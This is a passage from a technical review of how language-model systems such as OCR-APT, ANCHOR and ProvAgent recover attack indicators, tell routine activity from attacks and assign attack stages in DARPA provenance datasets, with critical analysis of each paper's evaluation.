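| E3 TRACE | 6/7 | 5/7 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| E3 THEIA | 5/7 | 5/7 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| OpTC 201 | 5/6 | 2/6 | 5/7 | 3/7 |
| OpTC 501 | 7/11 | 7/11 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| OpTC 51 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 4/6 | 4/6 |

Across the six machines, GPT-4o-mini's reports contain 42 of 57 indicators and Llama's contain 36. Half of that gap comes from OpTC 201, where Llama also missed two more stages. (The paper's text places this drop on OpTC 501, but its results table shows it on 201.) Llama did surprisingly well for such a small model, but Aly and colleagues found that its comprehensive reports were of lower quality, which these counts do not measure.

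On the OpTC machines, the reports were weakest on initial compromise and lateral movement. The files the attackers first delivered stayed inactive, so the detector had no unusual behaviour to flag. Lateral movement is easier to see in network traffic logs, which OCR-APT does not process.

These scores measure what the reports found but don't penalize what they wrongly included. On TRACE, GPT-4o-mini has a perfect score for stages even though its report adds lateral movement and data exfiltration to the four stages in the official account. Reports that named all eight stages for every attack would score 37 out of 37.

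The TRACE report also lists 14 indicators in its table, of which at most six can match the official list. Some of the others may be real traces that DARPA left out. The OpTC 51 report, for instance, includes a second program, `biGuWCmNsuCIG.exe`, that the malicious program had written to disk but that is missing from the official account. But many of the extra entries are ordinary system files, similar to the routine FreeBSD maintenance activity in the CADETS reports.

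### What the filter establishes

Aly and colleagues write that their design "fully mitigates hallucinations observed in the earlier approach". The filter gives some support for this claim if it refers only to invented names like `malicious.exe`, but the claim is much too strong if it covers every statement the evidence does not support.

The filter is simple. If L is the model's list of indicators and D is the document it came from, the filter keeps

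L′ = {x ∈ L : x appears in D}

Every name that passes the filter therefore appears in the evidence, so an analyst will not waste time looking for a file that was never there. But the filter does not test the report's other claims about those names.

An entity can exist and still be harmless. The TRACE report lists `libc.so.6` as an indicator of compromise, but this is the standard C library. Nearly every program on a Linux machine loads it, so it appears in the evidence and passes the filter. The report also makes the opposite mistake, describing `tcexec`, the attackers' own program, as "likely a legitimate executable" that someone may have exploited.

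A report can also identify an indicator correctly but describe its role wrongly. On OpTC 51, Aly and colleagues include 142.20.56.52 among the items that the report accurately identified, and explain that the attacker had scanned this address. But the address is listed in the report's table as external and as a potential command-and-control server, a machine from which the attacker sends instructions. An analyst who believed the table might block one of the attacker's targets.

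The filter also does not check causal links. It compares single names with the text, not which process acted on which file. In the false statement "`sshd` downloaded `/tmp/vUgefal` from 81.49.200.166", all three names would pass because they appear in the illustrative log above, even though the shell wrote the file.

A filter can only delete indicators, so it cannot reveal that the model overlooked `/var/log/devc` or that the detector never selected the events in which that file appeared. It might also remove a real indicator. The paper does not specify how the matching works, but if it requires identical spelling, the filter would delete a correct finding because the model wrote `vugefal` instead of `vUgefal`.

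OCR-APT also filters the list from each subgraph, the lists for each attack stage, and the lists from the extra context, but the published algorithm has no step that checks the prose the model writes after each filter. The model could still invent a file while writing the final report. The lists for each attack stage have a further problem, since the model extracts them from its own earlier reports. The paper doesn't make clear whether OCR-APT checks these lists against those reports or against the original events. If it uses the reports, a name that the model invented in one of them would pass the check.

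A stronger check would compare whole events. The model would have to state each finding as a process, an action, an object and a time, and a program would search the graph for a matching edge. This would catch the false statement about `sshd`, because the graph has no edge in which `sshd` writes `/tmp/vUgefal`. A matching edge would not show whether the event was malicious.

### What a usable report contains

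Aly and colleagues specify four parts for a report:

- a short summary of the attack
- a breakdown by attack stage
- a table of indicators, with each one's legitimate use and how likely it is that an attacker exploited it
- a log of actions, minute by minute

The parts of the report serve different readers. A manager may read only the summary, while someone who has to clean up the network needs the addresses and file names in the table. An analyst who doubts the summary can check the log of actions, the part closest to the evidence.

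*ProvAgent* (2026) describes a system whose reports also include a provenance graph of the attack and advice on repairing the damage. Including advice seems sensible, since readers of an incident report usually have to decide what to do next. It also makes mistakes more harmful, because someone may disconnect a server based on the advice.

Readers can check a report only if they can trace its statements to the log. Audit systems generally give each event an identifier, and a report could attach these identifiers to its claims. The identified events would support some claims more strongly than others. The table illustrates this with statements that might appear in a report on the CADETS attack.

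| Statement | What the log can show |
|---|---|
| `vUgefal` connected to 61.167.39.128. | One event |
| The shell wrote `/tmp/vUgefal` and then ran it. | Two events and their order |
| Data from 81.49.200.166 caused Nginx to start the shell. | A chain of events that makes this possible |
| The attacker sent Nginx a malformed request. | That data arrived, but not what it contained |
| `vUgefal` was trying to spread to another machine. | A connection, but not its purpose |
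| The attacker stole no data. | Nothing in any single event; someone has to search the whole log |

The statement about a malformed request is true. According to *TPPR* (2025), a paper on reconstructing attack paths, the attackers used such a request to load malware into Nginx's memory. The provenance graph doesn't record the text of the request or the contents of memory, so a careful report would present the exploit as an inference from what Nginx did next and cite the events that support it.

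OCR-APT's reports make this kind of checking laborious. The sentences the model reads contain names, actions and times, but the paper mentions no event identifiers. The final log groups actions by minute, and one line in the OpTC 51 report covers 171 events of one type and 94 of another, spread over 48 minutes. An analyst can search the original log for the same names and times, but may find several events that fit.

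ProvAgent keeps more of the evidence behind its report. Its language models share a repository that stores each confirmed indicator with its provenance evidence, and one of the models writes the report from this repository. A reader who doubts an indicator can then look at the specific evidence for it. That model can still misdescribe the evidence, so someone has to check the report against it.

OCR-APT could do something similar with a small change to its serialization. Each sentence would include the identifiers of the events it describes, and the model would have to cite them for every factual claim. A program could then check that the cited events exist and match the process, action and object in the claim. This would use more tokens, and the model might cite a real event that has little to do with its claim. But a reader could find most of those mistakes quickly, because they would know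 which line of the log to open.

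## Telling an attack from routine activity

A report can cite a real event for every claim and still describe an attack that never happened, because the model may have misread routine activity. Zheng and colleagues found several such mistakes in the CADETS reports that Aly and colleagues released with OCR-APT. The table lists five ordinary items on the FreeBSD machine, what each one does, and how the reports described it.

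| Item | Ordinary purpose | Interpretation in the reports |
|---|---|---|
| `vmstat` | Shows memory and processor statistics | Internal reconnaissance, gathering system information |
| `lsof` | Lists open files | Reconnaissance, collection, possible exfiltration |
| `devctl` | Passes on hardware events | Reconnaissance, command and control |
| `410.pkg-audit` | Checks installed packages for known vulnerabilities | Reconnaissance, possible removal of traces |
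| `411.pkg-backup` | Backs up the package database | Fileless execution, privilege escalation, persistence |

Most of these interpretations have some basis. An intruder who has just broken in may well run `lsof` to see which files are open, and malware often uses scheduled scripts to survive a restart. But the two package scripts are routine maintenance, and the reports described an attack based on them without any evidence that an intruder was involved.

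### Why general knowledge misleads

General security knowledge covers what a command can be used for. Whether a particular run is suspicious also depends on how often the machine normally runs that command, which a model cannot learn from manuals or incident reports.

*From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a record of normal activity on a FreeBSD machine. In that record, `vmstat` read three libraries and a timer device between 4,002 and 4,004 times each, which suggests that `vmstat` ran about 4,000 times. If an intruder also ran it once, about one run in 4,000 would be malicious. A model that knows only that intruders use `vmstat` would have no reason to treat that run differently from the others.

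In early tests, when Sun and colleagues gave language models logs that contained no attack, the models tended to label normal but less common behaviour as malicious. The models also missed the attackers' program on CADETS because it had been renamed `/tmp/vUgefal`, though they recognized `WinBrute.exe`, a known tool for stealing credentials.

### ANCHOR's records of normal activity

ANCHOR helps the analyst model tell an attack from routine activity by giving it a benign baseline, a record of what normally happens on the machine. For CADETS, it builds the baseline from three days of harmless logs.

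Part of the baseline describes how processes normally interact with one another and with the network. Individual network addresses vary too much to be useful, so ANCHOR records only whether each one is internal or external. It classifies them by the standard private address ranges, which seem a poor fit for the DARPA data. Machines on DARPA's test network had addresses such as 128.55.12.51, which lies outside those ranges, so the rule as described would treat a neighbouring machine as external.

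ANCHOR also keeps a card for each process, file or network object. The card gives the object's type and name, how common it is, what it usually does and interacts with, and a short summary. A hypothetical card for `vmstat` describes it as a very common process that reads system libraries and a timer device.

ANCHOR has no baseline for interactions between processes and files, because temporary files and changing paths make these interactions too noisy. It instead uses a list of high-risk file rules, which Zheng and colleagues drew from public threat intelligence. The rules cover techniques for stealing credentials, surviving a restart and moving to other machines.

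The model uses this material to judge one fragment at a time:

1. ANCHOR retrieves the interaction baselines most similar to a short summary of the fragment.
2. The model reads the fragment with these baselines, the file rules and any confirmed findings from earlier windows. It labels the fragment likely benign, suspicious or highly suspicious.
3. ANCHOR drops likely benign fragments and keeps highly suspicious ones. If the label is "suspicious", it looks up the card for every object in the fragment.
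4. If any object has no card, ANCHOR upgrades the fragment to highly suspicious without asking the model again.
5. If every object has a card, the model reads the cards and makes a second judgment.

The prompt instructs the model to rely mainly on the interaction baselines and to name the ones it used. The model must not call an action malicious only because the process has a suspicious name, or harmless only because the process is common. The prompt also allows the label "uncertain", but the published procedure has no step for handling it.

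On CADETS, the model first labelled `vmstat` suspicious. ANCHOR found cards for all the objects in the fragment, so the model judged `vmstat` again and changed the label to likely benign, which kept it out of the final report. The same happened with `devctl` and the two package scripts, but the model dismissed `lsof` at the first attempt.

The address 53.158.101.118, a real indicator from the attacks, was also rated suspicious at first. After the lookup it became highly suspicious, and the final report listed it as a command-and-control address. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether this happened because a card was missing or because the model revised its rating. A missing card seems more likely for an address that the attackers had just started using.

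### How much the baseline helps

Zheng and colleagues tested how much each part contributed by adding the parts one at a time on CADETS. With the selected evidence alone, the model recovered 7 of the 16 known indicators of compromise, a coverage of 0.438. Adding the interaction baselines produced the largest increase. The object cards raised coverage further, and the memory of earlier findings brought the full system to 14 of 16, or 0.875.

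The order of the additions may have favoured the interaction baselines, which were added first, when the model was still missing nine indicators. The object cards might have improved the result more if they had been added first. The test also covers only one dataset, where each indicator is worth about six percentage points.

Records of harmless activity help a model find malicious activity, perhaps because they show which interactions depart from the baseline, making the model less likely to overlook those interactions among hundreds of others. The rule about missing cards probably helps too, because attackers often introduce new files and addresses.

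A case study on E5 CADETS gives some idea of how many false alarms the baseline removes. ANCHOR's detector passed 23 windows to the model, 12 containing an attack and 11 harmless. The model found attack evidence in 14 and rejected the other nine, so at least two harmless windows must have contributed to the final report. If the model kept all 12 attack windows, it removed nine of the 11 false alarms.

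### An investigation that never ended

ProvAgent, which divides an investigation among several language models, makes similar comparisons. When its detector flags a process, one model retrieves harmless processes with the same name, which show how the program usually behaves, and harmless processes with similar behaviour, whatever their names.

The comparisons matter because the detector raises many false alarms. On E3 CADETS, it flagged 19 malicious nodes and 1,941 harmless ones. According to *ProvAgent*, most of the mistakes involve programs that make similar system calls. `sleep`, which waits for a set time, and `mv`, which moves files, both run briefly and perform nearly the same few operations. A process doing its ordinary job can therefore look like a different program.

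The paper reports tests of the system with each kind of comparison removed in turn, using DeepSeek-V3.2 on three CADETS attacks. The full system recovered 16 of 22 indicators. It recovered 15 without the same-name comparison and 18 without the similar-behaviour comparison, although the paper describes both removals as harmful. A less strict model might accept more real indicators along with more harmless entities, but the paper gives no false alarm counts for these versions.

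With both comparisons removed, the investigation never converged. Each time the model confirmed an indicator, the system examined the neighbouring processes, files and connections and proposed some of them as new leads. Real logs are full of irregular activity, and without harmless examples the model kept accepting these leads as attacks. Each lead it accepted produced more, until the system ran out of computing resources.

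A simple calculation shows why this can happen suddenly. Suppose each confirmed indicator produces ten new leads. If the model accepts 5% of them, 100 indicators lead to 50 more, then 25, and the search eventually stops. If it accepts 20%, 100 indicators lead to 200, then 400. The search must eventually end because the graph is finite, but the CADETS graph in this test has about 268,000 nodes.

In ProvAgent, another model reviews the whole story and discards indicators that don't fit, but the investigation never reached that step. Limiting the number of leads would have stopped the loop, but the list would still have been full of harmless activity.

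### Three other ways to use a baseline

OmniSec, SHIELD and the system in *From Alerts to Intelligence* all use records of harmless activity, but differ in how much of this information reaches the language model. The last is also called SHIELD, so "the Irvine system" is a clearer name for it; its lead author is at the University of California, Irvine.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe OmniSec (they are a different team from the one that built Kairos). It records the path names of processes and files and how often each pair interacts. During detection it picks out nodes whose names are unlike those in the record and looks for rare chains of events around them. For each event e in a chain, it calculates

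S(e) = D_out(source) · F(e) · D_in(destination)

Here F(e) is the share of the source's events that are of this kind and go to this destination. D_out is the source's share of all outgoing interactions on the machine, and D_in is the destination's share of all incoming ones. The rarity of a chain is −log₂ of the product of these scores, so a chain of uncommon events has a high rarity.

This formula may make routine maintenance jobs look suspicious. A backup script that runs once a week and always does the same thing has a very small D_out, so its chain looks rare even though the script is behaving normally.

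OmniSec then retrieves the most similar chains from its records of harmless activity and from published threat reports. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, reads them together with the suspicious chain and judges the node. In four of six tests on DARPA data, OmniSec wrongly flagged no nodes. In the other two, it wrongly flagged 2 and 13. The other detectors in the comparison wrongly flagged between 193 and 28,130.

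The comparison makes the other detectors look worse than they would in practice. Cheng and colleagues counted Kairos's anomalies before its step for reducing them to summary graphs. For another detector, ThreaTrace, they counted every node within two steps of a flagged node. But they measured OmniSec's results after a final step that removes anomalies with no causal link to others. They report no test of OmniSec without the harmless examples, so it is unclear how much those examples contributed.

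By contrast, *SHIELD* (Gandhi, Wudali and colleagues, 2025), from Ben-Gurion University, uses the baseline only to select evidence. A statistical model compares each new event with its 20 nearest neighbours and flags events that lie in unusually sparse regions. SHIELD then keeps the activity it can trace to a network connection and groups it into clusters. The language model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, assesses these clusters using what it learned in training about how systems normally behave.

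One weakness is that SHIELD represents processes, events and objects by numerical codes. Two programs with neighbouring codes may have nothing in common, so the distance between events may mean little.

SHIELD also updates its confidence scores over time. On CADETS, the model initially assigned a confidence of about 0.85 that a chain involving the mail server `imapd` and the download tool `wget` was an attack. As the processes continued to behave harmlessly, the model lowered the score to 0.75, below the alert threshold of 0.8, so SHIELD stopped raising alerts about the chain but continued to monitor it.

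The false alarm results for SHIELD depend on what Gandhi and colleagues count. They report no falsely flagged events on CADETS, 47 on THEIA, 251 on a Windows dataset and 35 in their own simulated attack. But SHIELD also flagged 24 half-hour windows on CADETS, and 17 of these were harmless. The count of zero probably covers only the events in SHIELD's accounts of the three attacks, while an analyst would also have to deal with alerts from the rest of the week. The main results include no test without the baseline.

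The Irvine system looks for exact matches between commands in the suspicious activity and commands in the baseline, then tells the language model how often each one appeared in the baseline with particular files or arguments. The figures for `vmstat` come from this lookup. Exact matching avoids confusing two similar programs, but it may find no match for a harmless command with a new argument.

To save space, the system includes only about half of each program's entries, chosen from common, moderately common and rare ones. A missing entry may therefore still have occurred during the harmless period.

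Sun and colleagues tested the system without these counts and report a surge in false positives, especially on THEIA. With the counts, the system wrongly flagged no entities on CADETS and three on THEIA. This comparison is the most direct evidence from these three systems that a baseline reduces false alarms.

| System | What the language model reads about normal activity | False alarms, E3 CADETS | False alarms, E3 THEIA |
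|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSec | Similar harmless chains of events | 2 nodes in two tests | 0 nodes in two tests |
| SHIELD (Ben-Gurion) | Nothing from the baseline | 17 windows | 4 windows |
| Irvine system | Exact counts for matching commands | 0 nodes | 3 nodes |

These numbers cannot be used to rank the systems, since a single window can contain thousands of nodes. The Irvine system also keeps only the three most anomalous half-hour windows and at most 500 events around the suspicious commands. This limits false alarms but probably also explains some of its misses, which include 32 of the 47 malicious nodes on CADETS.

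Even with the counts, its model made mistakes much like those in the OCR-APT reports. In two tests, it found real attacks but attributed too much of the surrounding activity to them. In one, someone had used `certutil`, a legitimate tool that attackers often use for downloads, to fetch a harmless program, `ywm.exe`, on a Windows server. The model flagged the program and all the related activity. In the other, the model called the Windows process `svchost.exe` malicious because the process had connected to unfamiliar external addresses.

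### When the baseline is wrong

All of these systems assume that the baseline period was free of attacks and that the machine still behaves much as it did then. New software can violate the second assumption. Suppose a company installs a monitoring tool the day after ANCHOR finishes its baseline, and the model labels the tool suspicious because it contacts an external server. Since the tool has no card, ANCHOR raises the label to highly suspicious without a second judgment, and the finding can influence how the model interprets later windows. `vmstat` avoided this only because it had been running during the baseline.

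SHIELD's language model flags processes it does not recognize, which is a problem because a public model is unlikely to recognize a program that a company wrote for its own use.

Workloads also change without new software. ANCHOR trained on CADETS data from Monday to Wednesday and used Thursday's data to set thresholds. A job that runs only at weekends or at the end of the month would not appear in that data. The last attack in the test took place nine days after the training data ended, so the results don't show how well the baseline would work after several months.

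Cheng and colleagues regard this kind of change as the main cause of false alarms in anomaly detection. In their example, a familiar sequence of events ends in a new way, with data going to an external address. The transfer is harmless if the address belongs to a business partner, but the company's logs may not show this, so someone has to supply a list of partners.

The obvious remedy is to keep updating the baseline. ANCHOR lets analysts add false alarms to the record of normal activity and confirmed attacks to the high-risk rules. This should work well for a new monitoring tool. However, an analyst who wrongly dismisses a real attack would teach the system to dismiss it next time. Automatic updates are riskier still, because, as Cheng and colleagues warn, an attacker could act slowly enough to avoid alerts until the malicious behaviour became part of the baseline. (An AI agent would make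 updating harder, since its normal activity can change with every task.)

SHIELD's falling confidence scores could create a similar opening. If an intruder behaves harmlessly for long enough, the score might fall below 0.7, at which point SHIELD stops tracking the activity. Inactivity alone may not be enough to escape tracking. On THEIA, a malicious process was dormant between the first and third days, but SHIELD still connected the two periods and raised its confidence from 0.85 to 0.91.

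The most serious failure is a compromise that is already present when the baseline begins. If malware on a server contacted its operator every five minutes, it would do so 864 times over ANCHOR's three training days. The detector would learn to predict these connections, the interaction baseline would list external communication as normal for that process, and the malware's card would describe it as common. If the malware was still active on the day used for calibration, it would appear in all 96 windows and its rarity score would be zero. The malware might never reach the model, and if it did, the baseline would be evidence that it was benign.

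Gandhi and colleagues describe the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which the attackers went undetected for more than nine months and compromised 18,000 organizations. An affected organization that recorded a few days of "normal" activity during that time could have included the attack in its baseline.

Researchers who train on the days before the attacks in the DARPA data cannot test how a system performs when its training logs already contain part of an attack. Zheng and colleagues explicitly exclude contaminated training data from the threats they consider. *ProvAgent* and Sun and colleagues both tested mimicry, in which an attacker adds harmless-looking events to disguise an attack, and found that their systems still performed well. But mimicry changes the activity under investigation and leaves the baseline clean. A more relevant test would put part of the attack into the training logs and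 measure how many indicators the model still recovered.

The high-risk file rules in ANCHOR offer some protection against a contaminated baseline because they come from outside the machine. A rule about credential theft would still apply if the theft had begun before the baseline was recorded. But the prompt gives the interaction baselines priority, so the model might still classify the theft as routine.

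*ProvAgent* suggests generating harmless logs in a controlled sandbox or reusing profiles from similar machines. Comparing machines would help if only one of them had the malware, but not if they had all received it in the same software update. A sandbox can start from a clean installation, but it will lack much of what makes a real machine unusual, such as its users' habits and the monitoring scripts that run `vmstat` thousands of times.

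## Assigning events to attack stages

After the analyst model has separated an attack from routine activity, it still has to identify what each event contributed to the attack. An event's role affects how defenders should respond. They need to immediately block an address that still sends instructions to malware, whereas an address that the attacker used once to break in is mainly of historical interest.

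The model's input is usually a fragment of the graph, such as a process with its files and connections, and sometimes a summary of earlier findings. Its output is a stage from a fixed list. OCR-APT and ANCHOR use the same eight stages. OCR-APT's prompt names the stages without defining them, and ANCHOR's published prompt has a placeholder where the definitions go. The table therefore describes the stages as security analysts usually understand them.

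| Stage | What the attacker does | Closest ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Initial compromise | Gets a first foothold on a machine | Initial access |
| Internal reconnaissance | Explores the machine and its network from inside | Discovery |
| Command and control | Sends instructions to malware and receives replies | Command and control |
| Privilege escalation | Gains more powerful rights, such as root | Privilege escalation |
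| Lateral movement | Moves to other machines | Lateral movement |
| Maintaining persistence | Makes sure access survives a restart | Persistence |
| Data exfiltration | Sends stolen data out | Exfiltration |
| Covering tracks | Deletes or hides evidence | Defense evasion |

ATT&CK is much more detailed. *CLIProv* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 14 tactics and 177 techniques. Execution, which means running malicious code, is one of the tactics with no counterpart among the eight stages. On CADETS, running `/tmp/vUgefal` is execution, but a model limited to the eight stages has to label it as something else, perhaps privilege escalation because the program ran as root.

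Many events also fit several stages. Cheng and colleagues describe the connection from `vUgefal` to 61.167.39.128 as an attempt to spread, which is lateral movement. Li and colleagues say the attacker downloaded `/var/log/devc` through the same connection, which sounds more like command and control. The six official stages that Aly and colleagues list for CADETS do not include lateral movement. If researchers who have read DARPA's report disagree about this connection, a stage that a model assigns from the log alone can hardly be certain.

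### Labelling by prompt

The simplest method is to give the model the list of stages and ask it to choose. OCR-APT asks the model to include stages "where applicable" in its report on each subgraph, then asks for the main indicators of each stage in turn. ANCHOR asks the model to judge whether a fragment is suspicious and, at the same time, to assign it exactly one stage.

One stage label per fragment is often too few, because a fragment contains everything a process did in a 15-minute window. In that time, Nginx could receive the exploit, start a shell and begin exchanging messages with the attacker's server. An indicator can still be assigned several stages if it appears in several fragments. For example, ANCHOR labelled a file called `minions` as both initial compromise and command and control.

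### Retrieving similar attacks

Another method is to show the model a similar, labelled piece of a known attack. *An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ANANKE that does this. ANANKE uses the Cyber Kill Chain, a list of seven attack phases from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

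ANANKE first builds a knowledge base from logs of known attacks:

1. It keeps the log entries related to entities that are known to be malicious.
2. A language model divides these entries into phases. For each phase it writes a summary of the behaviour, a list of the important entities, and a description of what probably came before and after.
3. ANANKE cuts long phases into pieces of at most 20 events and converts each piece into a vector, so that it can search for similar events later.

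An investigation starts from an alert. ANANKE collects the events around the entity that caused the alert and around its direct neighbours, sorts them by time, and splits them, again into pieces of at most 20. For each piece, it retrieves the most similar entry in the knowledge base. The analyst model, DeepSeek-R1, reads the events, the retrieved entry and a summary of the investigation so far. It then updates the summary and names any new malicious entities, which ANANKE investigates in the same way. When nothing is left to examine, the model writes a report organized by phase.

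Across 15 attacks on Windows and Linux, ANANKE caught 97.1% of malicious events on average and wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless ones. Dai and colleagues also tested how much the phases helped, using four attacks on single Windows machines. The system wrongly flagged 36.2% of harmless events without a knowledge base, 6.3% with a knowledge base that had simple annotations instead of phases, and 0.2% with the full knowledge base.

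Organizing examples by phase seems to help the model recognize malicious events. Dai and colleagues didn't score the phase labels, so it is unknown whether it also helps the model name the right phase. For their tests on new attacks, they built the knowledge base from these same four Windows attacks, and they don't say explicitly whether they removed each attack from it before testing on that attack. On one attack with an unfamiliar exploit, ANANKE caught 80.5% of malicious events.

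The retrieval step has two weaknesses that could affect how stages are assigned. A language model wrote the phase labels in the knowledge base, and Dai and colleagues report no human check of them, so a wrong label could mislead every investigation that retrieves it. ANANKE also always retrieves the closest entry, however poor the match. Since all the entries come from attacks, ANANKE gives the model an example of an attack phase even when the events are harmless.

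### Matching logs to threat reports

CLIProv labels events by matching them to descriptions of attacks rather than by generating text. Li and colleagues train two copies of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that turns text into vectors. One copy encodes sequences of log events and the other encodes descriptions of attacks. Training places each log sequence close to its description in the same vector space, so the system can later find a description for a new sequence.

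To make the training data, CLIProv groups causally connected events and starts a new sequence after any gap of more than 20 minutes. Li and colleagues matched each attack sequence by hand with the corresponding part of an attack report and used GPT-3 to reword the descriptions for variety. They gave every harmless sequence the description "This is a benign sequence."

If vᵢ is the vector for log sequence i and uᵢ is the vector for its description, the training loss for that sequence is

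lossᵢ = −log [ exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ) ]

The product v · u measures similarity, the sum runs over all the descriptions in the comparison, and τ is a parameter that starts at 0.07 and changes during training. With two descriptions and τ at 0.07, the loss is about 0.0002 if the sequence has a similarity of 0.8 to the right description and 0.2 to the other, and about 8.6 if the similarities are swapped. CLIProv calculates the same loss from descriptions to logs and averages the two.

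To label a new sequence, CLIProv compares it with 10,358 texts from ATT&CK, most of them a sentence or two about how a group or program used a technique. It assigns the sequence the technique of the closest text, or labels it harmless if the closest text is the benign sentence.

CLIProv found all four attack sequences in the CADETS test data and all three in the THEIA test data with no false alarms, although seven sequences is a small sample. On a dataset from industrial devices that was not used in its training, it found 86% of attack sequences, and 61% of its alarms were correct.

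Li and colleagues list the techniques it assigned but give no accuracy score for them. Their example from THEIA, an attack through a browser extension, is not reassuring:

- CLIProv labelled the first sequence as a drive-by compromise, in which someone visits a malicious website. The closest text was about fake browser updates. Li and colleagues count browser extensions as the correct technique, which ATT&CK places under persistence rather than initial access. (The drive-by label may actually be the better stage, since the attacker used the extension to get in.)
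- The closest text to the second sequence was about malware that changes "profile, login, and run command files" to survive a restart. But in this attack `profile` was the name of the attacker's own program, so the match may rest on a coincidence of names.

Even a correct technique label may not identify the attack stage. CLIProv labeled the second sequence event-triggered execution, which ATT&CK lists under both persistence and privilege escalation. CLIProv also assigns only one technique to each sequence. It gave one of the two CADETS test attacks a single label, for communicating over an ordinary application protocol such as HTTP, although the attacker must have done more than that.

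### ANCHOR's case memory

A single fragment may not contain enough evidence to identify its attack stage. For example, an analyst would interpret an outgoing connection differently knowing that the same process was exploited an hour earlier. ANCHOR therefore keeps a case memory for each queue of linked windows. The memory contains a running summary of the attack, a set of confirmed stages and a card for every confirmed fragment. Each card records the fragment's suspicious interactions, its stage and the reasons for the judgment.

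Only fragments that end up rated highly suspicious enter the memory. If Eₜ is the set of cards after window t, then

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ ∪ {fragments in window t rated highly suspicious}

The two-day Nginx attack on E5 CADETS shows the benefit. On 16 May, ANCHOR flagged `nginx` and assigned it a stage. The next day, after a failed attempt through another address, the attackers controlled the machine through 128.55.12.233, which had not appeared before. ANCHOR added this address's communication with `nginx` to the existing case as command and control, and the final report covered both days as one attack.

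The same mechanism could preserve an early mistake. Suppose that in the first window the model correctly rates a connection to 81.49.200.166 as highly suspicious but labels it data exfiltration instead of initial compromise. Only the rating determines whether the card enters the memory, so the wrong stage is stored too. In the next window, the model is told that the attacker has already stolen data, so it might interpret an ordinary search through files as preparation for more theft. The new card would then seem to confirm the old one.

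The published procedure has no step that removes a card. The prompt for updating the case instructs the model to combine the old stages with the new ones and keep those with confirmed evidence, but the mistaken card would look like confirmed evidence. The prompt also gives priority to the record of normal behaviour, which should help with false alarms, but that record contains little about which stage an attack has reached.

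Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether the model could recover from a wrong stage planted in the memory. Their test of the components on CADETS gives only a rough idea of the benefit. Adding the baselines and the memory raised the number of recovered indicators from 7 to 14, and the number assigned to the correct stage from 2 to 6. At the earlier proportion, 4 of the 14 would have been correct, so about half of the improvement came from finding more indicators.

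### Finding an indicator is easier than placing it

Stage-attribution accuracy is the share of all known indicators that the model recovers and places in a correct stage. The table gives ANCHOR's results on all six datasets, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | Recovered | Placed correctly | Share of recovered indicators placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 CADETS | 14/16 | 6/16 | 43% |
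| E5 CADETS | 13/15 | 10/15 | 77% |
| E3 THEIA | 7/7 | 4/7 | 57% |
| E5 THEIA | 10/14 | 7/14 | 70% |
| E3 ClearScope | 3/14 | 2/14 | 67% |
| E5 ClearScope | 7/18 | 2/18 | 29% |

ANCHOR recovered 54 indicators in total and assigned 31 of them to the correct attack stage. An analyst who relied on its reports would therefore be misled about the stage of more than two in five.

The choice of evidence affects placement even more than recovery. The same analyst model placed only 13 of the 48 indicators it recovered from Kairos's selection, and 4 of the 38 it recovered from Orthrus's. Zheng and colleagues think this is because these detectors produce static graphs, in which the order of events is hard to see. But the model was given only fragments in a common format, not the graphs themselves, so the cause may instead be which windows it read and how well its memory could connect them.

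Changing the model made less difference. ANCHOR placed 6 indicators on E3 CADETS and 4 on E3 THEIA whether it used DeepSeek V4 Flash or the older GPT-4o-mini. Both are cheap models, and a stronger one might do better.

These scores are hard to judge without a simple rule to compare them with. Many indicators are external addresses, so a program that labelled every such address "command and control" might do fairly well. Zheng and colleagues report no such comparison. Their measure also counts an indicator as correct if the model assigns it any one of its correct stages, and they mention no penalty for also assigning wrong stages when they define the measure.

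### How a report can detect five of six stages

Aly and colleagues report that OCR-APT detected five of the six attack stages on CADETS. Zheng and colleagues checked the same released reports and found only 3 of the 16 indicators in a correct stage. Both results can be true because stage detection measures whether the report identifies a stage that occurred, while stage attribution measures whether each indicator is under the right heading.

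The invented example below uses names from CADETS and a simplified answer key.

| Stage | Answer key | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Initial compromise | 81.49.200.166 | `/tmp/vUgefal` |
| Command and control | 78.205.235.65 | 78.205.235.65, 81.49.200.166 |
| Privilege escalation | `/tmp/vUgefal` | `411.pkg-backup` |
| Internal reconnaissance | `/etc/passwd` | `vmstat`, `lsof` |
| Maintaining persistence | `/var/log/devc` | `411.pkg-backup` |
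| Covering tracks | `/tmp/vUgefal` (deleted) | Not mentioned |

The report names five of the six stages. It recovers three of the five distinct indicators in the key but assigns only 78.205.235.65 to the correct stage. Its only evidence for three of the stages is routine FreeBSD activity. Its headings give a roughly accurate picture of the attack, but someone using the report to clean up the machine would remove a backup script and leave `/var/log/devc` in place.

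### When an attack doesn't follow the chain

Attackers repeat, skip and abandon the steps that a kill chain presents as a sequence. An intruder who reaches a second machine may start again with reconnaissance and privilege escalation. On E5 CADETS, the attackers broke in on two consecutive days. ANCHOR's set of confirmed stages cannot record the second break-in, because "initial compromise" is already in the set. The cards and the summary can still record the repetition if the model detects it.

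That attack is the closest any of these four systems came to being tested on stages out of order. A better test would be to rearrange the steps of a known attack that don't depend on one another and measure whether the labels change.

The expected sequence of stages can also lead a model to infer a missing stage. Zheng and colleagues see an advantage in letting the model treat privilege escalation as a logical continuation once it has confirmed initial compromise and command and control. This is reasonable when the evidence is ambiguous, and human analysts do it too. But the label then depends partly on what attackers usually do, and one who already has root access has no need to escalate.

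ANANKE builds in a similar expectation, because each entry in its knowledge base describes the probable next phase. Some phases should normally be missing from the evidence. Weaponization, for instance, takes place on the attacker's computer, so the victim's audit log would have no trace of it.

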